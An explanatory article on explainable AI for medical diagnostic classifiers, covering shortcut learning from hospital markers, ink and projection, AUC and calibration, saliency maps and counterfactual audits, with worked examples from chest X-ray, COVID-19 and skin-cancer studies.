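# Explainable AI in medicine: auditing diagnostic models and informing clinicians

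## Diagnostic classifiers, shortcuts and explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people how AI models arrive at their outputs. In medicine, it is mainly applied to diagnostic models, which take a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a patient's record and output a score for each possible diagnosis. These models can do very well in testing by using cues that are not signs of disease, such as a marker on the film whose shape differs between hospitals. Researchers use explanation methods to look for such cues before a model reaches patients, and some developers also show doctors an explanation beside each prediction. Whether the methods work for either purpose is disputed.

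### Training a classifier and reading its score

A diagnostic model of this kind is a classifier that learns from labeled examples instead of following rules written by its developers. To build one that detects pneumonia, developers collect images already labeled as pneumonia or no pneumonia and use them to train a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, has about seven million). For each image, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1. The training program computes a penalty that grows with the difference between the score and the label, then slightly changes every adjustable number in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. After enough passes over the images, the scores mostly match the labels. The network can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the penalty, whether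 or not the pattern is related to the lungs.

The labels have problems of their own. For the large public collections of chest X-rays, software extracts most of them from the text of radiologists' reports, and it stumbles on phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two collections, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. (They drew equal numbers of images for each finding, so this is not the error rate of a whole collection.)

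A score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of disease only if the model is calibrated, so that about 20% of the patients who score 0.2 have the disease. To act on a score, someone also has to choose a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ovarian tumours, where surgeons often operate more extensively once the estimated probability of cancer reaches 10%. A surgeon who uses that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed.

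Researchers often work with log odds instead of probabilities. The odds are the probability of the diagnosis divided by the probability of its absence, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log odds of 0. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 and log odds of about 1.4, and 20% gives about −1.4. The scale is convenient because a classifier's final step typically adds up contributions in log odds, then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a marker in the corner of an X-ray adds 2 to the log odds. It raises a probability of 10% to 45%, but a probability of 90% only to 98.5%, so the changes in probability differ even though the marker's contribution is the same.

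The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a classifier separates diseased patients from healthy ones. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then reach any sensible threshold for treatment.

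### Internal and external tests

Developers hold back some images during training and compute the AUC on them. This is an internal test if the images come from the same source as the training data. An external test uses patients from a different hospital or dataset.

A classifier's performance can change a lot at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it at Stanford and in Hanoi. On the findings that the NIH and Stanford shared, the average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On those that the NIH and Hanoi shared, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where a panel of radiologists had supplied cleaner labels. The decision thresholds transferred much worse. With the threshold set on NIH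 data, the model caught 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH and under 1% at Stanford, although it still generally scored Stanford's edema patients above those without edema.

Rafferty and Rajan found a much larger drop in AUC than Chapagai and colleagues did when they tested NIH-trained models on Stanford images. Their DenseNet-161 fell from 0.921 internally to 0.516, and six other networks did about as badly. They tested against software-extracted labels, while Chapagai and colleagues used radiologists' consensus. The labels can't be the whole reason for the larger drop, since a DenseNet-161 trained on Stanford data reached 0.848 against the same noisy labels. The two teams also chose different findings and different X-ray views. An external AUC seems to depend on how researchers assemble the test as well as on the model.

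### A shortcut, worked through

Suppose a team wants to detect a lung disease and collects 500 X-rays of patients from hospital A and 500 of healthy people from hospital B. Technicians at A place a metal "L" in the corner of each film, and technicians at B use a differently shaped one. The signs of disease are faint and vary between patients, while each hospital's marker is sharp and looks the same every time. Suppose also that the trained network detects only A's marker, and outputs 0.9 for X-rays that have it and 0.1 for all others.

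The team tests the model on 100 new films from A and 100 from B, which form 10,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. In each pair, the diseased patient's film has A's marker and scores 0.9, and the healthy patient's has B's marker and scores 0.1, so the AUC is 1.0. Hospital C then tries the model on 30 diseased and 70 healthy patients. C uses a third style of marker, so every film scores 0.1, all 2,100 pairs are ties, and the AUC is 0.5. (If C's markers sometimes resembled A's for reasons unrelated to disease, the AUC would still be about 0.5.) Because the model classifies every patient at C as healthy, its accuracy there is 70%, which might not look alarming.

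The marker here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in a simple network trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images that followed this pattern. When the shapes could appear in either kind of position, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the original labels equally well, so testing on more images from the same source cannot show which of them a network uses.

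*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that networks tend to rely on whichever cue is simplest to fit. It also lists other names for this, including "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) identifies scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and uneven demographics as typical sources of shortcuts in medical images. The example of the invented hospitals is realistic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes COVID-19 classifiers whose developers had taken all the positive images from one source and all the negatives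 from another.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known real precedent is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient-care network. The share of images with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too ill to travel, and the labelling software there also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 classifiers on the NIH data, on the Mount Sinai data and on both together, and always tested them on patients held back from training.

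| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were for the single-hospital models tested at Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reliably detect a modest drop.

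The pooled model's AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set is odd, because the same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. At those pneumonia rates, roughly three quarters of such pairs in the mixed test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank these pairs correctly from the hospitals alone. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and scored each patient by the average pneumonia rate of the hospital, they got an AUC of 0.861.

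A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps of its evidence highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would have done little to prevent identification, because when the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient ones without error. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Rafferty and Rajan later repeated the exercise with four public collections and again got nearly perfect identification,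 compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

A network may be able to recognise a hospital, but this doesn't prove that a pneumonia classifier uses that information. To test whether it does, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

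| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifiers did on the internal test. In every set where the hospitals had different rates of the diagnosis, the classifiers did significantly worse at Indiana than internally, and when the rates were equal the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that the classifiers used the hospital to predict the diagnosis. The evidence that their performance at Indiana declined is weaker, because with 39 cases the margins of error are wide and overlap.

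The pooled model had apparently learned about both pneumonia and hospitals, and the internal test could not separate the two. It had the biggest shortcut available, but it also had the highest AUC of the three models at Indiana, where its knowledge of the other two hospitals was no use. Geirhos and colleagues later described the study as showing a model that predicted pneumonia without learning much about the disease, which goes further than the data support.

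Some shortcuts would still work at a different hospital. Zech and colleagues mention chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects drains would appear accurate wherever doctors treat the condition, but would miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

### Families of explanation

Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate method explains the output of a model that has already been trained. The most common is the saliency map, a heat map that scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Some methods, such as the widely used Grad-CAM, calculate this influence from the network's internal values. Others alter parts of the image and record how the model's output changes. A saliency map shows which areas influenced the output, but the viewer has to work out what about those areas mattered.

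A counterfactual image is a realistic version of an image, altered so that the model's prediction changes. A second network typically generates it and keeps the changes small. If changing only a corner marker switches the prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy", that is a fairly direct sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

Concept methods can test only features that researchers have already thought of and can name, such as "chest drain". The researchers gather images with and without the feature, find the corresponding pattern in the network's internal activity, and measure how strongly the output responds to that pattern.

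Other methods explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that most influenced it. They might show, for example, that a pneumonia diagnosis traces back mainly to training films from one portable scanner, which a heat map would probably not reveal.

Other researchers build models that are interpretable by construction, so people can read the model's own computation without a separate explanation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features, such as "narrow joint space" (an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025)), and then uses them to predict the diagnosis. A prototype model compares the image with a set of typical cases. *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening* (2026) argues that a fixed set of prototypes may be too limited for the variety of real patients.

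### Two uses

In an audit, developers, researchers or regulators systematically study what a model relies on across many cases. They have time to look at a thousand heat maps, notice that the corner of the film is often highlighted, and test whether the model relies on the markers there by swapping them and measuring the change in log odds. Researchers have audited skin-cancer classifiers in a similar way, using altered photographs. An individual explanation can be vague or even wrong without ruining the audit, provided that the pattern across cases is real and someone follows it up.

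The other use is to explain a single prediction to the clinician responsible for the patient. Chapagai and colleagues describe the assumption behind this use, that a reader who sees a heat map beside the prediction will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. The clinician has a single map, little time, and no way of swapping markers. A sign that this particular prediction is wrong would help. An explanation method could be good enough for auditors and useless at the bedside, so each use needs its own evidence.

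### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study bedside use often ask whether explanations increase doctors' trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows the model's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily the two get mixed up. It cites two teams that both said they measured trust. One defined it as the share of cases in which people went along with the model, and found that heat maps and examples raised it. The other used a questionnaire and found that its explanations made no difference. People may also say they trust a system and then ignore it, or distrust it but follow it because they are overworked.

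Relying more on a model is not in itself an improvement, because the model is sometimes wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Measuring either requires knowing the right answer in each case, and most of the experiments they reviewed also recorded the person's own judgement before revealing the model's. Of those 22 experiments, 20 tested novices, so they provide limited evidence about doctors.

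Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the model diagnoses 80 of them correctly. The doctor follows the model in 70 of those 80 cases and in 15 of the 20 it gets wrong. The doctor therefore rejects 10 correct answers (underreliance), accepts 15 wrong ones (overreliance), and makes 75 correct diagnoses. If a persuasive heat map then leads the doctor to follow the model every time, underreliance falls to zero, overreliance rises to 20 cases, and correct diagnoses rise to 80, the same number the model gets right on its own.

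## The case for auditing before use: COVID-19 chest radiographs

In 2020, researchers published dozens of classifiers that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington suspected that these models had learned shortcuts, so they rebuilt models of the same kind and audited them. They concluded that explainable AI "should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment". The study came out as a preprint in October 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

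They ask developers or researchers to audit models, and do not claim that a heat map beside each prediction helps a doctor. In a 2021 news article from the university's Allen School, Janizek warns that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that its problems become clear only when someone looks at many. They want better data as well as audits. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help look for likely confounders. Their more contentious claim is that a model can pass a test at a new hospital and still depend on shortcuts.

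### Positives from one source, negatives from another

The team built its first dataset in the same way as those used for the published models. Nearly all its negatives come from the NIH collection, which has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at a single US hospital. The positives come from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of 408 X-rays of 262 patients, which its creators gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Of those X-rays, 312 were positive for COVID-19, and most of the rest showed other kinds of pneumonia.

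DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. A confounder is anything associated with the diagnosis in the data that isn't part of the disease. Normally the association is partial, so a model that relies on the confounder makes mistakes that training penalises. Here almost any difference between the two sources (marker style, cropping, how patients stood) predicts the label nearly as well as the disease itself could. On the counts above, a model that identified only the source of each image would have an AUC above 0.999.

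The team intended the second dataset as a fairer test. Its negatives are 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in Valencia, Spain. Its positives are 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region. All the negatives still came from one collection and all the positives from the other, but there was reason to expect fewer differences between the two because they came from the same region and one research group published both.

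### The drop at the other hospitals

The team trained the main model, a DenseNet-121, five times on each dataset, using different random splits. They tested it on unseen films from the same dataset and then on films from the other one. The preprint gives these average AUCs for the main model and two variants.

| Classifier | Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
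| Main model | Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| COVID-19 as the only output | NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.990 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19 as the only output | Valencia | 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Positives must show signs on the film | Valencia | 0.973 | 0.74 |

DeGrave and colleagues say that the first model lost half of its performance. It scored 0.492 above chance on internal test data and 0.26 above chance on external data, a loss of 47%. The model trained in Valencia lost 60%, so its more uniform dataset did not help.

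A drop like this could have causes other than shortcuts, and the team tested three. One was the network's capacity, since a large network can fit more incidental detail than a small one. Neither AlexNet, an older and simpler network, nor a logistic regression on 1,024 general image features had an external AUC above 0.70. Another was the label scheme, since the main model also scored 14 other findings. A version that scored only COVID-19 had the same gap.

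The third possibility was that the task had changed between datasets. Authors tend to choose clear cases for published figures, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking X-rays. A model that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 could therefore still do badly on Valencia positives that lacked them. To test this, the team relabelled the Valencia X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible COVID-19. The gap between internal and external AUC shrank from about 0.30 to 0.23, so a changed task may explain a little of the drop but not most of it.

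That left shortcuts as the best explanation, without identifying any.

### Expected Gradients

The team used a method called Expected Gradients to make saliency maps showing which parts of a film the classifiers used. The simplest kind of saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a marker's brightness runs from 0 (no marker) to 1, and the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rise from 0 to 4 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay at 4. On a film with a fully bright marker, the gradient is zero, so the map would show the marker as irrelevant even though it raised the log odds by 4.

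An earlier method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem by comparing the film with a reference image. It fades from the reference to the film in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the difference in brightness between the two images. If the reference has no marker, the gradient in the example is 8 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second. The average is 4 and the difference in brightness is 1, so the marker is credited with the full 4.

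The result depends on the reference, however. Many users choose an all-black image, and then a black pixel in the film differs from the reference by zero and can never count as important, even if the model relies on it. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed averaging over many references drawn from real data:

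φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here φᵢ(x) is the importance of pixel i in film x, and f is the model's output. The computer picks a random reference image x′ and a random number α between 0 and 1. It blends the two images in the proportion set by α, calculates the gradient of the output with respect to pixel i at that blend, and multiplies it by the difference between the film and the reference at that pixel. E is the average over many such draws. The importances of all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output for the film and its average output for the references.

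DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training films as the references, so each map divides up the difference between one film's score and the score of a typical negative film. If half of those negative films had the example's bright marker, the marker's importance would be 2 instead of 4. Although the choice of references can change the maps in this way, the team got similar maps for several films when they drew the references from the other dataset. They also found that replacing the pixels with the highest importance changed the model's output more than replacing random ones.

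The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources. In the GitHub-COVID films, they highlighted arrows and other annotations added for publication, which appeared in no other source. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart or the diaphragm. On one positive film, the diaphragm was the only region highlighted. Radiologists don't routinely use those areas to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these highlights reflect differences in how patients stood and in the direction of the X-ray beam.

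### CycleGAN

The team also generated altered films to see which features of the highlighted regions mattered. They used CycleGAN, a method that Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) developed in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* for tasks such as turning horses into zebras in photographs. CycleGAN needs only a set of images of each kind, with no matched pairs. That suits medicine, where nobody has two films of a patient that differ only in the disease.

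CycleGAN trains two generators at once. Generator G takes a negative film x and tries to make it look positive, and generator F takes a positive film y and tries to make it look negative. Each generator has an opponent, called a discriminator, that tries to tell its output from real films. The discriminator D that judges G's work outputs the probability that a film is a real positive. Both networks train on the adversarial loss:

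E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

D is trained to maximize this loss, and G to minimize it. If D scores real positives 0.9 and G's imitations 0.1, the loss is about −0.21. If G's imitations become so good that D scores every image 0.5, the loss falls to about −1.39. F and its own discriminator are trained the same way in the other direction.

This alone would not produce useful explanations. G could satisfy the discriminator by turning a negative film into a convincing positive of an entirely different patient, and a comparison of the two films would be meaningless. The cycle-consistency loss prevents this by requiring that a film survive the round trip:

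E[|F(G(x)) − x|] + E[|G(F(y)) − y|]

The bars denote the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images. When G turns a COVID-negative radiograph into a positive one and F turns it back, the result should match the original, which is hard to achieve unless G has kept most of the patient's anatomy. The cycle loss would not work on its own either, because generators that change nothing satisfy it perfectly. Training both generators took about a week for each dataset, compared with about five hours for a classifier.

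The generators increased the opacity of both lungs to make films look positive and reduced it to make them look negative. Opacity in both lungs is a real sign of COVID-19, so a network can learn some signs of the disease from these datasets. But the generators also often added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN is trained without the classifier, so a particular classifier might use only some of the differences it learns between positive and negative radiographs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on the altered radiographs and scored the results against the original labels. The AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Valencia, meaning that the classifiers now usually ranked a former negative above a former positive. The generators had evidently changed most of what the classifiers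 used. Because the generators changed the lungs, markers and borders together, this test could not show how much each one contributed.

### Moving markers and shoulders

To isolate single cues, the team edited films by hand. They swapped the patches containing the markers between one positive and one negative film and, as a control, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also noticed that the shoulders sat at the upper border of the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones, so they copied a negative film's shoulders and collarbones into its top corners, again with 1,000 random patches for comparison. They later repeated the shoulder experiment on a second film.

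| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Reported shift | Random patches with a larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film with the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film with the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative film with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Second negative film with shoulders moved up | −8.75 | −3.33 | +5.42 | 6 of 1,000 |

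(The last column follows from the p-values in the preprint. The outputs for the first shoulder edit actually differ by 6.47, so one of the printed numbers must be a slip.)

A shift of +13.85 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^13.85, or about a million. The model's odds that the negative film showed COVID-19 were roughly one to a million before the edit and about even with the other marker in place. The positive film's odds fell by a factor of about 280, from 22,000 to 1 down to 79 to 1, which is still a probability of almost 99%. With a threshold of 50%, none of the four edits would have changed the diagnosis, though the marker on the negative film raised the probability almost to the threshold. The classifiers apparently combined several cues, and the marker had a strong effect.

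The team also swapped a pair of markers that the saliency maps had not highlighted. The outputs changed by less than 0.1, no more than random patches would have changed them. So in these examples, an auditor could use the maps to tell which markers affected the model's outputs.

The edits are the strongest part of the study because they measure the classifier's behaviour directly, without relying on anyone's reading of a heat map. But the team edited only a few films of its own choosing. The results show that a marker or the shoulders can greatly change the output, but they don't show how much the average prediction depends on either.

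### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

Tests at a new hospital had already exposed a problem before anyone drew a saliency map. DeGrave and colleagues argue that the audit was still useful because such tests catch only the shortcuts that stop working at the new hospital. They would miss a cue such as a chest drain, which works at any hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues suggest two cues that a COVID-19 classifier might rely on. One is the patient's sex, since men and women may have COVID-19 at different rates. The other is projection, the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam passes from back to front in the standard view (PA), but radiographers use the reverse (AP) for patients who are too ill or isolated to get into position. The team trained networks to predict sex and projection from radiographs, then tested them on the other dataset. The AUCs were at least 0.949 for both, so a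 COVID-19 classifier could easily detect either cue at a new hospital.

For such a shortcut to work, the model must be able to detect the cue, and the cue must predict the disease in the same direction at both places. The study's counts suggest that projection did not. In Valencia, 58% of the positives were AP films, compared with only 5% of the negatives. In the first dataset, 40% of the NIH films were AP, compared with 26% of those from GitHub-COVID. If a model had learned from the first dataset that AP suggests a healthy patient, that cue would have badly skewed its predictions in Valencia, and its external AUC would understate how well it could detect the disease from the lungs themselves.

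The positive collections in both datasets had more men, but the difference was small. A model using only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.54. Shoulder position is a better candidate, because in both datasets it differs in the same way between the average films from the positive and negative sources.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of the performance vanished at the new hospitals and that some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also worked there. That is plausible, but they did not measure the second part, and a shortcut that reversed at the new hospitals, like projection, would make the contribution of genuine signs look smaller than it was. Whatever the exact share, an external AUC cannot distinguish a sign of disease from any other cue that works in both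 places.

In the Allen School article, DeGrave explains why even a shortcut that works everywhere can be harmful. A model might infer a patient's age from the radiograph and raise the score because COVID-19 is more common in older people. The association is real, but a physician expects the score to reflect patterns of disease in the image. A physician who has already considered the patient's age would therefore count it twice.

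### Ten models on British patients

A later benchmark removed the worst of the confounding by taking positives and negatives from the same national collection. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations, 8,337 of them positive, from 25 hospital centres in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The designs included COVID-Net, one of the best-known models from 2020. They tested all ten on unseen films from the same collection, films from Leeds that they had excluded from training, and films from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

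| Test set | Films | AUC across the ten models | AUC of COVID-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHS collection | 824 | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.63 |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. With more uniform data, the internal scores were far lower, and the scores in Leeds were only slightly below them. One would expect this if the source of the films had produced both the original high scores and the gap between internal and external scores. The comparison is imperfect because Harkness and colleagues also used labels that were harder to predict. They counted a film as positive if the patient tested positive at any time from 14 days before the X-ray to 28 days after it, so some positive films would have shown no signs of the disease.

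The fall in performance on the Granada data has several possible causes. The Granada collection used a much shorter window of 24 hours around the test, and it included many mild cases. The best model missed about 94% of the mild cases and a third of the severe ones. Every Granada film was a PA view, so a model that had learned to use projection could not have relied on it there.

There is some evidence that the models used projection. In the training data, 83% of the positives were AP films, against 65% of the negatives, so projection alone gives an AUC of 0.59. The best model gave more false positives on AP films in Leeds, and its saliency maps consistently highlighted the borders of the heart, whose appearance varies with projection. Some maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes. If hospitals everywhere use AP views for their sickest patients, this is the kind of shortcut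 that DeGrave and colleagues warned about, and a test in Leeds would not expose it. But sicker patients also have more of other diseases, which could cause false positives regardless of projection. Harkness and colleagues did not edit films to separate these two explanations.

The benchmark's clearest findings came from splitting the test results by patient group, without any explanation method. The best model's AUC in Leeds was 0.79 for people who had never smoked and 0.51, about chance, for current smokers. Among Leeds patients whose records showed whether they had another kind of pneumonia, excluding those who did gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for Leeds as a whole. The models had trouble distinguishing COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, which is a serious fault in a COVID-19 detector but not a shortcut like relying on markers in the image.

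### An audit that found nothing

COVID-Net's developers, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), had already done their own explainability audit. They trained the model on 13,975 X-rays from five public collections, only 358 of them from COVID-19 patients. All 8,066 patients without pneumonia came from a collection that supplied no COVID-19 cases. The model classified 93.3% of the test images correctly and detected 91% of the COVID-19 cases.

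Wang and colleagues used GSInquire, a method that marks the regions most critical to a decision, to check that their model was not relying on things like "embedded markup symbols" or imaging artefacts. In the several example films they show, the critical regions were mainly in the lungs, and they said they had validated that the model was not using improper information. *COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021) used data from 16,656 patients in at least 51 countries. It reports that the new model's behaviour in an explainability check was also consistent with clinical interpretation, and that radiologists' readings supported this.

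The two teams audited different models. DeGrave and colleagues designed their first dataset to imitate the data behind models such as COVID-Net, but trained their own networks on it. DeGrave explains in Physics World that researchers usually publish directions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that because training involves randomness, the same directions can produce many different models. His team built hundreds. COVID-Net itself may therefore have ignored markers. Its developers' audit is weak evidence that it did, because they describe examining example films qualitatively but don't describe any experiment in which they changed a marker and measured the output.

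This is a problem for the idea of requiring explainable AI before use. COVID-Net would have satisfied a rule that merely required developers to apply an explanation method. By contrast, the audit in Washington covered many films, tested the suspected cues by editing them, and compared each edit with random ones. A useful rule would have to require that kind of testing, probably by people with no stake in the result. The COVID-Net paper's three authors were all affiliated with DarwinAI, a company that specialises in explainable AI.

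### Whether hospitals used the models

Wang and colleagues described COVID-Net as "by no means a production-ready solution". But in November 2020, a company announcement in AIwire's *Red Hat and DarwinAI Collaborate on Deep Learning-Based COVID Screening Tool* (2020) said DarwinAI and the software company Red Hat would speed up COVID-Net's deployment to hospitals. A research group at Boston Children's Hospital was to help adapt the software for clinical and research use.

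The Allen School article reports evidence that multiple hospitals deployed COVID-Net, but not whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests and hospitals worried about liability, though he acknowledged that complete information was not available. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), however, covers COVID-19 AI tools more broadly and reports that hospitals had used some without proper testing.

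*AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* (Morton, 2022) describes an observational study that tracked a model's performance in real time on patients' X-rays at 12 hospitals. The model had looked promising on a public dataset, but it did worse than radiologists on the hospitals' own patients. The researchers judged it inadequate for diagnosing people who came in with symptoms.

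## Auditing skin-cancer classifiers and apps with altered images

Skin-cancer classifiers can rely on shortcuts too. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a suspicious mole, and in 2018 a Stanford team noticed that its classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included one. Doctors also mark such moles with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) measured the ink's effect on a classifier that already had European approval as a medical device. Using a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that also reveals deeper layers of the skin, they photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas (the deadliest form of skin cancer) with and without ink. They then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

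| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Benign moles called melanoma | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell only slightly because the ink tended to raise every score, which left most of the ranking intact. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was common in the melanoma photographs used for training. The classifier did even better on the cropped photographs than on those without ink. Something else in the surrounding skin may have been causing false alarms, or the classifier may work better when the mole fills the frame.

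In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues hid the lesions. Networks given only the surrounding healthy skin distinguished malignant from benign lesions better than networks given maps of the features dermatologists look for. The researchers believe the skin-only networks relied heavily on differences in how the photographs were taken. That is plausible, though the skin around a lesion can also contain real medical information.

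### Why heat maps say little about a mole

Winkler and colleagues made simple saliency maps, which linked the false alarms to the ink. Ink is easy to pick out on these heat maps because it has its own place in the photograph. But the features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma often overlap. A mole can be unusually dark, contain several colours and have an irregular mesh of pigment (an "atypical pigment network") within the same few square millimetres. A map that highlights the mole doesn't show which of these features raised the score. The effect of a pink tint over the whole photograph is no easier to identify from a map, because the tint has no particular location.

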